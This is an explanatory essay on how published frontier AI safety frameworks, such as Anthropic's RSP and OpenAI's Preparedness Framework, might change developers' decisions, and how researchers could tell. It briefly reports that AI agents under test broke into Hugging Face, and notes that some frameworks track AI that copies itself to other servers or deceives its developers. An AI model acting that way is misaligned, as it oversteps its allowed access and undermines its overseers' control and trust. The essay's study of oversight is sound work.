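# How published AI safety frameworks shape developers' perceived options and decisions

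## What is a published AI safety framework, and what could it change?

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable of their day) sets out which dangerous abilities it tests those models for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

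### The parts of the document

A framework begins with a list of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The list is limited to risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through other policies. METR found that OpenAI's three risks were also the most common across the twelve companies, though some companies also track AI that copies itself to other servers or deceives its developers.

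For each risk, the company names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards. OpenAI has two per risk, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human help. Both levels are defined by what people or machines could do in the world, which developers can't determine directly from test scores.

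OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

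A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A company can train the model to refuse, monitor what users ask of it, or give the riskiest functions only to vetted customers. It can also guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run them without any filter. In METR's count of December 2025, all twelve companies described safeguards for release and eleven described protection of the weights. Nine committed to halting a release under stated conditions, and eight to halting development.

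Somebody then has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The executives appoint the group's members and can act without it, although the board may reverse their decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the equivalent judgement to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In both companies, the person responsible for the business also makes the final decisions on risk below board level.

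The companies also decide how their frameworks can be amended. At Anthropic, the board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. OpenAI sends amendments through the same advisory group and executives who handle releases. The companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, including a February 2026 rewrite that dropped an implied promise to pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

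Small amendments can matter too, because how tightly a rule binds a company depends partly on how easily the company can change it. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the deadline to six months on the ground that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be right.

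### One commitment, from test to decision

These documents centre on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". Heron, a hypothetical model whose developer follows OpenAI's 2025 rules, serves as an example here, with invented figures.

Heron, an AI model, is six weeks from release. Its developer has already decided that a score of 70% on a set of questions about laboratory work with pathogens would indicate High capability. The version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests scores 78%. Staff write this up in a Capabilities Report and send it to the advisory group.

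The score does not bind the group, which can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. The group asks for more evidence, so researchers run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without Heron. Those with Heron complete twice as many steps. The group concludes that Heron is High, which satisfies the "if" condition.

Now the developer can release Heron only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a second report listing the ways a terrorist might get help from Heron, the safeguard that blocks each one, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. A filter for biology questions is ready, but outside testers get past it in an afternoon. The group could ask for further tests, but it recommends limiting the biology functions to vetted laboratories while engineers rebuild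 the filter. The chief executive agrees, and Heron comes out on the original date with those functions switched off for most users.

People used their judgement at nearly every step of the procedure, even though it looks mechanical on paper. A different group might have attributed the 78% to a badly made test, and "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that it is not meaningfully adding to the overall risk.

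If Heron had reached Critical, the rule would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any when it published the rule. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing.

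### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 while advising several parties on such policies. Anthropic (2023) announced its RSP on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. A week later, METR published its general account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted a developer to name the AI abilities it could not yet handle safely, the protections it relied on, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer also had to be prepared to pause if protections fell behind, and to let outsiders check that it was keeping its commitments.

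Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) appealed partly because people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the danger remote could both accept a rule that stopped development only when tests found a danger. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In October 2023, after some readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation, it reworded its text to make clear that it was not.

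The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put the chatbots of the time at level 2. It left level 4 undefined, but Anthropic promised to write the safety measures for that level before any model reached level 3. The announcement gave the pause commitment little emphasis, saying that the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if they advance faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government support for such policies, emphasised the commitment more, calling it perhaps the most notable thing about the RSP.

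OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. When governments and companies met in Seoul that May, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only companies with detailed policies among those that signed the summit's pledges, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

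In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One pledge was "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if a company could not manage severe risks, as quoted in DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). Companies without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies signed later. There were still twelve published frameworks in March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

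### Options, decisions and justifications

Suppose that Heron's developer had never written a framework. Would the meeting have gone differently? It might have, and in more than one way.

The people present might have seen other options. A perceived option is a course of action that the people deciding consider both available and defensible. Without a written threshold, an engineer who wanted to hold back the biology functions six weeks before launch would have had to persuade colleagues that doing so was reasonable. With one, holding them back is a familiar step, and ignoring the test result may not seem like a serious option to anyone. A framework can also add less cautious options. OpenAI's clause about rivals, for example, makes it respectable for an executive to suggest lower safeguards. Much of this depends on framing, the choice of words and categories that makes some options look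 normal and others unthinkable. In 2023, Anthropic compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, which few people regard as a moratorium.

A framework might change the decision itself, meaning what the company does about the release date, access limits, the filter and security spending. It can do this even when everybody already knows the options, by acting as a forcing function, a rule or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic counts this among the past successes of its RSP, though that is the company's assessment of itself.

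Lastly, the developer would have explained its decision in different words. A justification is the account a company gives of a decision afterwards, in a launch report or a blog post. Outsiders can read the justifications and see some of the decisions, but they rarely learn which options people considered and dropped. They can therefore easily mistake a framework's vocabulary in a public statement for proof that the framework affected the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency of the company's work on stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Readers can't tell from that statement alone whether the break-in would have made the work urgent without the evidence about Astra.

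A framework can also change how a company justifies a decision without changing the decision. Suppose the protection for Heron's weights is late and the chief executive intends to release the model anyway. If the framework includes a promise to pause, with an exception for when rivals are careless, the company invokes the exception and argues that Heron adds little to a danger that already exists. Without such a promise, the company publishes a frank report that the risk is high and argues that the benefits outweigh it. In either case, the company releases Heron on the same day, with the same filter and the same weak protection for its weights.

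Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as facing roughly this choice in 2026, with actually pausing as a third option. They prefer the frank report, because the exception would have given the company a reason to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. Their argument for candour is a good one, but neither wording would have prevented the model's release.

### Safeguards and pace

Safety decisions also have two outcomes that people tend to conflate: which safeguards a company adopts, and how fast it develops and releases its models. In the first version of the Heron story, the framework changed the safeguards but not the release date. A company may also do the opposite, delaying a launch by a month without changing its safeguards.

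The first frameworks were meant to manage risk mainly through safeguards, with pauses as a fallback. METR described a responsible scaling policy as committing a developer to succeed at protective measures if it wants to keep scaling up. In 2023, Anthropic assured customers that its policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and described a pause as the consequence of its safety work falling behind. Under that design, a framework that works perfectly adds safeguards without ever slowing development, and a pause is a sign that some safeguard came late. A year without pauses is therefore equally consistent with a framework that worked and one that everyone ignored.

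The two outcomes are also not fully independent, because safeguards use staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. An overhead of that size could slow development even if no one announces a pause.

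## How could a document change a developer's decision, and how would we know?

A framework changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. We can't observe what the company would have done, so the evidence is always indirect, and which evidence matters depends on how the framework is thought to have influenced the decision. Sociologists and political scientists have described several ways a document can influence an organisation, most of them decades before the first AI safety framework. Their theories lead to different expectations, and under one of them a company could adopt an excellent policy and carry on much as before.

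### Pressure to do the work

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that it had hoped the original would work partly as an internal forcing function. By making certain safeguards a condition of launching or even training a new model, the policy would show a large and growing staff that the safeguards mattered.

A biology filter for the hypothetical model Heron requires work from people who don't report to one another. Researchers train it, engineers fit it into the live service, and account managers deal with customers, such as a chemistry teacher, whose harmless questions it blocks. Without a rule, the filter is just one of many tasks for each of them. Once the company has said publicly that Heron can't ship without the filter if it's rated High, anyone who delays the filter also delays the launch.

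If frameworks work this way, safeguards should progress faster as a model nears a threshold, and the effort should go into the items the document lists. Safety work outside the document should get no such boost, and may even lose staff. The case for this idea would be weaker if engineers had the filter well under way before the rule existed, or if companies without a rule built filters just as early. Anthropic's favorable assessment of its own forcing function can't settle either point.

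The same pressure can affect the test instead of the safeguard. If a rating of High would delay a launch, everyone involved has a reason to hope for a lower one. Borderline models would then be rated just below the threshold more often than just above it. Test results are sometimes unclear enough to allow this. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes clearly approached a threshold while its staff remained unsure whether they had passed it. However, the company says it applied the safeguards anyway in those cases, whereas a self-serving reading of the tests would have led it not to.

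Pressure can also come from outside. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down face "audience costs" at home, and that this helps make their threats believable. Similarly, customers, employees, journalists and regulators can hold a published promise against a developer that breaks it. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies heavily on this kind of pressure. Its new safety roadmap contains public goals that the company will grade itself on, and states that these are not hard commitments.

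A forcing function could work even in a confidential policy, but reputational pressure requires outsiders to know about the policy. If reputation is the main reason companies keep their promises, we would expect them to keep promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report on release day, more reliably than promises that outsiders can't check, such as restricting which employees can copy the weights. If a company dropped a prominent promise and lost no customers, staff or goodwill, that would be evidence against the reputation explanation.

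That evidence is hard to interpret, though. If the penalty for retreating from a promise is severe enough, companies won't retreat, and we will rarely see the penalty imposed. An absence of punished retreats could therefore mean that the penalty is severe or that it doesn't exist. Companies can also reduce the penalty in advance by making smaller or vaguer promises.

### Conformity and ceremony

Companies also watch one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three processes that make organisations in an established field similar, which they called isomorphism. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by bodies with power over an organisation, such as governments and funders. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations that are unsure what to do copy others. Normative isomorphism spreads through professions, as people with similar training change employers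 and take their methods with them.

*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes one of the cases behind the theory: WNET, the largest public television station in the United States. The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding that WNET relied on, and the station didn't want to upset its critics in Washington. WNET had many small, autonomous departments, but consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. The station came to look like any other broadcaster.

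AI developers face all three pressures. California's publication law is coercive, any company unsure how to handle unfamiliar risks could copy METR's template, and safety researchers move between the companies. The theory predicts that frameworks will grow alike in structure and vocabulary regardless of each company's own test results. It also predicts that new frameworks will appear more often after a law, a summit or a rival's publication than after an alarming test result. Anthropic's hope for a Race to the Top is the optimistic version, in which companies copy good practice, but under the same theory they could also copy a rival that weakens its commitments.

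Similar documents don't prove that anybody copied. *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* points out that many researchers reversed the original argument by treating isomorphism as the cause of ideas spreading, when it was meant to be a possible result. Organisations may also end up alike because they face the same practical demands. Twelve companies may all test whether their models can help with bioweapons because they fear the same thing. To show copying, a researcher would want to find features that make little sense for the company that adopted them, or a drafting history that leads back to a rival's text.

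A policy may not reach the people doing the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources, but following them to the letter often gets in the way of the work. Organisations therefore let daily practice differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

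Meyer and Rowan also described the signs of this gap between formal structure and practice. Goals become vague, managers leave awkward matters to professionals without checking closely, and inspections become a formality. Organisations also tend to lack information about results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but avoid figures on how many they cure. Organisations in the same industry therefore look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. None of this requires bad faith. Employees often believe in the formal structure and work informally to get good results, and Meyer and Rowan thought this might even be the most reasonable response to rules that don't fit the work.

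The theory probably applies to some parts of an AI company more than others. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but not whether its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. A company could therefore run a disciplined product operation alongside a largely ceremonial security policy.

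Some organisations deal with the conflict by promising reform, which Meyer and Rowan considered only a partial solution because it makes the present structure look inadequate. Frameworks that leave the safeguards for the most dangerous models to a later version could be read as making such a promise. Anthropic says it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. That is also plausible, and we can't tell which reading is right from the wording alone. If inspectors with full access found that daily practice matched the text, and their criticisms then changed the work, that would be strong evidence against decoupling.

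### Categories that create practices

A framework may also help create what it describes. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term "performativity" in lectures in the 1950s to describe how people use words to do things, such as make a promise. The sociologists Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie later applied it to economics. In MacKenzie's best-known case, Chicago traders began using a mathematical formula to price options in the 1970s, and market prices then moved closer to the formula's results.

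*The modes of performativity*, a review by Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie (2025), defines performativity, roughly, as an act of description that changes the people, devices, relationships or other descriptions involved. Such acts don't always succeed. Following Callon, the review lists conditions that help: the description is credible and authoritative, the people putting it forward have legitimacy, and its audience is receptive.

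Defining a risk level in a framework could change what a developer does. Before 2023, no developer had a "level 3" model. Once a framework contains that category, the company can put somebody in charge of it, give it a budget, buy tests for it and write reports about it. Customers and regulators may start to ask about it. After a few years the industry may have a recognised set of level 3 safeguards, even though nobody has found that risk naturally divides into levels.

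Performativity is too easy to confirm if we use the idea loosely. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, a philosophy preprint from 2026, identifies a "generic" sense in which a scientist's assertion is performative if it has any downstream effects at all. Every framework is performative in that sense, because each has some effect, however trivial. Mäki's more useful complaint, in *Performativity*, is that sociologists blur the difference between constituting something and causing it. When the chief executive declares Heron to be High, the policy's rules make it High, just as a batter is out when the umpire says so. Whether the declaration leads anyone to build a better filter is a causal question that needs evidence.

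In its causal form, the theory predicts that developers will give more tests, staff and money to hazards the framework names and sets a threshold for than to equally serious hazards it doesn't name. We could check this at OpenAI, which took persuasion off its list of risks in 2025. If the category sustained the work, OpenAI should have tested less for persuasion afterwards. If the same people kept running the same tests, the category mattered less than the theory implies.

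Practice can also change gradually while the categories stay the same. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studied the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals that engineers had expected to stay intact. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She stressed that the people involved were mostly following the rules, so her account is relevant to companies with detailed procedures.

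A written threshold could slow this drift, because anyone can compare current practice with the original line. A review procedure could also speed it up if each review ends with official approval of the latest exception. If normalization is under way, small exceptions should accumulate, each justified by the one before, and thresholds should rise after models come close to them. Anthropic's longer testing deadline fits that pattern, but it fits a sensible correction equally well, and one change isn't enough to tell which it is. A company that later reversed its exceptions, or tightened its rules as often as it loosened them, would not fit Vaughan's account.

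### The null hypothesis

The alternative to all these mechanisms is that frameworks record what companies would have done anyway. On this account, the people in charge were already worried about bioweapons and would have filtered biology questions regardless, and somebody wrote the intention down. This is the null hypothesis, the assumption that frameworks have no effect, which the evidence has to overturn.

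The null hypothesis is easy to confuse with decoupling, because both imply that the document changes little. But under decoupling the practice doesn't match the text, whereas under the null hypothesis it matches very well because the practice, or at least the intention, came first. A company that keeps every promise in its framework is therefore behaving as the null hypothesis predicts, and may only have avoided promising anything difficult.

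The null hypothesis is harder to defend if a company takes a costly step it hadn't planned when the rule calls for it, while a similar company without the rule does nothing. It is also harder to defend if a company changes the wording for unrelated reasons and its practice changes soon after.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Work on the named safeguards speeds up as a model nears the threshold | Companies without the rule build the same safeguards just as early |
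| Reputational cost of retreat | Companies keep promises that outsiders can check better than promises they can't | A company drops a prominent promise and suffers no loss |
| Isomorphism | Frameworks grow alike after a law, a pledge or a rival's publication, whatever each company's tests show | Frameworks diverge as companies learn about their own risks |
| Decoupling | Similar documents, varied practice and little real inspection | Inspectors with full access find that practice matches the text |
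| Performativity | Tests, staff and money follow the named categories | Unlisted hazards of similar seriousness get the same treatment |
| Normalization of deviance | Small exceptions accumulate, each resting on the last | The company reverses exceptions, or tightens as often as it loosens |
| Null hypothesis | Practice comes before the text and doesn't change when the text does | The rule leads to a costly, unplanned step that a similar company without the rule doesn't take |

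Several of these could be true of the same company. A rule about misuse filters might act as a forcing function while the security rule next to it changes no one's work. A document's effect also depends on its affordances, meaning what its wording makes easy, hard, permitted or impossible for a particular person.

### Comparing companies and comparing years

Comparing companies that have different rules can't by itself show that the rules change decisions. If developers with strict thresholds held back more models than developers with loose ones, the rules might not be the reason. People who worry about AI risk tend to write strict rules and also tend to hold models back, so we would see the same pattern even if no developer ever consulted its framework. Their worry is a confounder, something that influences both the rule and the outcome.

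One way to reduce this problem is to compare a hazard that a company's framework covers with a similar one that it doesn't, since the same leadership is responsible for both. But companies choose which hazards to cover, and presumably choose the ones they already care about, so some of the problem remains.

Rules imposed from outside offer a more promising test. California's law binds reluctant developers as well as willing ones, so if a reluctant developer became more careful afterwards, that might be evidence that its framework had an effect. But the law also has its own consequences, and the company might be responding to its lawyers' fear of the state while ignoring the framework they drafted.

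Twelve published frameworks are also too few for a researcher to adjust statistically for each company's size, money, leadership and model strength all at once. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sees great value in comparing a few matched cases but thinks such comparisons urgently need evidence from within each case.

A researcher could instead compare the same company before and after it adopts a rule. This holds much of the company's character constant, but not outside events. If a developer tightened its framework in August 2026 and behaved more cautiously that autumn, the reason might be the Hugging Face break-in in July, which would have alarmed executives with or without the new wording. An industry-wide shock can make any rule adopted around the same time look effective. Steadily growing model capabilities can do the same, since later models would probably have received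 stronger safeguards anyway.

Combining the two comparisons helps. Say that a company takes an average of 20 days between final tests and release before it adopts a rule, and 45 days afterwards. A rival that never adopts the rule goes from 18 days to 38 over the same period. Looking at the first company alone, we would credit the rule with 25 extra days. But the rival added 20 days without any rule, which leaves 5 that the rule might explain. (All these figures are invented.)

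The subtraction is valid only if both companies would have responded to the shock in the same way without the rule, and if the rule affected only the company that wrote it. The theory of isomorphism gives us reason to doubt the second assumption. If the rival slowed down because it was copying its neighbour, the rule may have caused many of those 20 days as well, and the comparison would show a small effect where there had been a large one. The more frameworks spread caution through the industry, the more this method underestimates their effect.

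### Following one decision

These comparisons leave much open, so researchers also need to look closely at individual decisions. Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for evidence that each rival explanation predicts. Collier suggests starting with a good narrative or a timeline, then asking which events must have happened for each explanation to be right.

Suppose Heron comes out four weeks late, and its developer's framework required stronger safeguards once the model reached High. The hypothesis is that the company would have released Heron sooner without the threshold. But engineers may instead have found a bug, chips may have arrived late, or executives may have wanted to avoid a competitor's launch. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the same executives would have waited for the biology filter even without a rule.

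Collier describes four kinds of test, which differ in what we learn from passing or failing them:

- A hoop test is one that the hypothesis must pass to stay in contention. If the threshold caused the delay, the people who moved the date must have known or suspected that Heron had reached it. Should the calendar show that they moved the date on 3 May, and that nobody had any worrying results until 10 May, the hypothesis is in serious trouble. Passing the test proves little, since they could easily have known about the results and delayed for another reason.
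- A smoking-gun test works the other way round. An internal memo, dated before the decision, saying that the clause on High models rules out the planned release would strongly support the hypothesis. Its absence would do less damage, because people settle many things in conversation.
- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the balance slightly. A former employee's recollection that people "took the framework seriously" that spring would be an example.
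- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete recording of every conversation about the release date might come close. Such evidence is rare, though a researcher can sometimes get the same effect by combining several weaker tests.

The boundaries between these tests depend on what the researcher already believes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a timid man is suspected of a savage killing. His timidity clears him if we assume that timid people never do such things, but it only counts somewhat in his favour if they occasionally do. Similarly, someone who thinks companies never write safety memos for show will treat the Heron memo as near-proof, while someone who has watched lawyers prepare a file will give it less weight.

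Side effects can also be evidence. If the threshold really delayed Heron, it should have had effects beyond the main decision. For example, the company might have told a cloud partner that the filter was unfinished, or borrowed engineers from another product to complete it. Collier calls these auxiliary outcomes. They are usually weak evidence, but people writing a flattering history of the decision are less likely to have thought of them.

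### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' theorem expresses the reasoning behind these tests mathematically. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, uses it to correct his earlier description of hoop tests as necessary and smoking-gun tests as sufficient. He came to think this wording was misleading because no evidence about a single case justifies complete certainty. Evidence makes an explanation more or less likely, and we can use the theorem to calculate by how much.

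It needs three numbers. The prior is the probability that we give the explanation before seeing the new evidence. The other two are the chance of finding that evidence if the explanation is true, and the chance of finding it if the explanation is false. Writing H for the explanation and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

Suppose that, before opening any files, we put the probability that the threshold caused Heron's late release at 0.4. Then we find the dated internal memo citing the clause. We judge that the chance of finding such a memo was 0.6 if the threshold caused the delay and 0.1 if it didn't.

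Of 100 delays like this one, we would expect the threshold to have caused 40, and we would find a memo in 24 of those. We would also find a memo in 6 of the other 60. The threshold would therefore be the cause in 24 of the 30 delays with a memo, so finding a memo raises the probability that the threshold caused this delay from 0.4 to 0.8.

Now suppose we had found no memo, only a press statement, issued after the delay, that cites the same clause. A company that delayed because of the threshold would very probably mention it, so we put that chance at 0.9. But a company that delayed because of a bug would also rather talk about its safety process, so we put the chance that it cites the clause at 0.7. Out of 100 cases, we would expect such a statement in 36 of the 40 where the threshold caused the delay and in 42 of the other 60. The probability that the threshold caused the delay is therefore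 36 out of 78, or about 0.46, which is only slightly higher than the 0.4 we started with.

The press statement is weak evidence, even though it is more likely than the memo if the hypothesis is true. The strength of evidence depends on what Bennett calls the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance if it is false. This ratio is 6 for the memo and about 1.3 for the statement. Explanations that companies write after a decision have this weakness because the companies know by then what happened and who will be reading, and a framework gives them respectable language whatever the real reason was. A memo written before the decision can be self-serving too, but its writer didn't know how things would turn out.

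Evidence can be consistent with a hypothesis and still make it less likely. If Heron's release came the day after a late shipment of chips arrived, the threshold could still have caused the delay, since the filter could have been ready on the same day. But that timing is far more likely if the chips caused the delay, so learning about the shipment should lower our confidence that the threshold did.

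If the memo and the press statement are independent, having both raises the probability from 0.80 to about 0.84. The probability stays at 0.80 if the press office copied its statement from the memo, because the statement then adds no evidence. Likewise, a dozen news articles that repeat the company's announcement add no evidence beyond the announcement itself.

Some researchers think that explicit calculation is impractical for this kind of work and gives a false impression of precision, and the numbers for Heron do come from judgement. Bennett replies that anyone who draws a conclusion from a memo is already making these assumptions, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. For example, a sceptic who thinks companies often write such memos for show might raise the 0.1 to 0.3, and the memo would then lift the probability only to 0.57. The disagreement would then be about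 how often companies do this, which somebody could investigate.

The calculation also treats the threshold as either the cause of the delay or irrelevant to it, but causes can work together, as Bennett acknowledges. The Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra may both have been necessary to make OpenAI's safeguard work urgent. Or perhaps either would have been enough on its own. In that case the work would have been just as urgent without the evidence about Astra, so our definition would not count that evidence as a cause, even though it might have been decisive had the incident not happened.

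Outsiders also seldom see internal memos. If we could search all of the developer's files and found no memo, the probability that the threshold caused Heron's delay would fall from 0.4 to about 0.23. But if only one in twenty such memos ever became public, finding none in public would lower the probability only to about 0.39. A memo that the company chose to release would also be weaker evidence than one that surfaced in a lawsuit, since the company would be more likely to publish documents that support its account.

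Weak clues can add up if they are independent. Suppose we have four, each 1.5 times as likely if the threshold caused the delay as if it didn't: a job advertisement, a cloud partner's notice to its customers, a former employee's account and the dates on a test report. If they are independent, together they raise the probability from 0.4 to about 0.77, nearly as much as the memo does. If all four come from the same company briefing, they count as one clue, and the probability rises only to 0.5.

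## What do the frameworks require?

To judge whether a framework changed a decision, we first have to know what it required of the people deciding. A sentence that sounds like a rule may require less than it seems to, because it says "may", doesn't name who has to act, or is subject to a later clause that lets an executive set it aside. Researchers who have read the documents closely find that the frameworks leave senior staff a great deal of discretion, although some of these researchers claim more than the wording supports.

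### A scale for reading clauses

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, applied affordance theory to version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The theory comes from psychology, and designers later took it up to explain why people use the same object in different ways. In 2016 Davis and Chouinard developed a version with a scale of six verbs, and Davis is also a co-author of the OpenAI study. An online form can illustrate all six:

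- **Demand:** the form won't submit without an email address.
- **Request:** it has an optional box for a phone number.
- **Encourage:** the box for the newsletter comes ready ticked.
- **Discourage:** the link for deleting an account is four pages deep.
- **Refuse:** the date field won't accept letters.
- **Allow:** people can enter a nickname, and nothing pushes them either way.

Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them. Saying that a form "demands" or "refuses" something is shorthand for how hard it is to do otherwise.

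The answer also depends on whether the person notices what the object makes possible, has the skill to do it, and has the standing to do it in their culture or institution. Coggins and colleagues give the example of a football, which leads to a game only if someone finds it, knows how to play and lives among people who want to join in. With a safety policy, standing probably matters most, because a junior engineer and a chief executive can have very different powers to act on the same sentence.

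### What the study found at OpenAI

Coggins and colleagues first compared the risks that OpenAI's framework singles out for testing with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. The framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of those categories. In three more, it requests research but not systematic evaluation. In the other 18, which range from unfair discrimination to environmental harm, it merely allows evaluation.

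OpenAI also tracks three risks, but the match is a coincidence because the repository groups risks differently. It puts cyberattacks and weapons in a single category, so hacking and biological weapons together count once. It counts AI that speeds up AI research twice, as a dangerous capability and as a possible failure of governance. A catalogue that divided weapons more finely would have produced a different fraction.

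Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI also runs tests this framework doesn't cover, such as checking its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and deception. The count therefore shows that the framework is narrow, as OpenAI intended, not that the company ignores 21 kinds of risk. But even within the weapons category, the framework doesn't cover lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

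Coggins and colleagues then used the scale to code the clauses relevant to each of three decision-makers: the chief executive (or whoever the chief executive designates), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's chief executive has by far the most freedom. The chief executive appoints the advisory group and is responsible for funding the safety work. The group's members serve one-year terms, so a member who objects to a launch may soon need the chief executive's support to stay on. The chief executive can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the same clause.

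Coggins and colleagues code that last clause as allowing the chief executive to make a decision that bypasses the group's tests and advice, and as refusing the group's members any power to block the chief executive's decisions. A clause's strength depends on whose position is being considered, so the method only works if the reader settles that first.

The board committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board "may reverse a decision". The study codes this as a request for oversight because nothing requires the directors to exercise it. It also argues that the committee lacks independence because the chief executive helps lead it. Its source for the chief executive's role is a 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, so this may be out of date.

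### When a rival goes first

The study finds that OpenAI's framework could let it lower its safeguards for a type of risk if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and may lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and meet the conditions described earlier. It must also share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

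According to Coggins and colleagues, the clause supports the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom on safety without outside regulation. OpenAI says it promises to stay more protective than the rival in order to prevent such a race. The more careless the rival is, the less that promise prevents. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 60%. OpenAI could let its own filter fall to 65% and still keep the promise. The only remaining limit would be the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

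In a less conspicuous passage, OpenAI allows rivals' models to be considered without any of these conditions. It lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the things the advisory group should consider when deciding whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. If another company already has a dangerous model on the market, safeguards that would otherwise be insufficient might therefore look sufficient, and OpenAI would have nothing to announce. The study's tables omit this passage.

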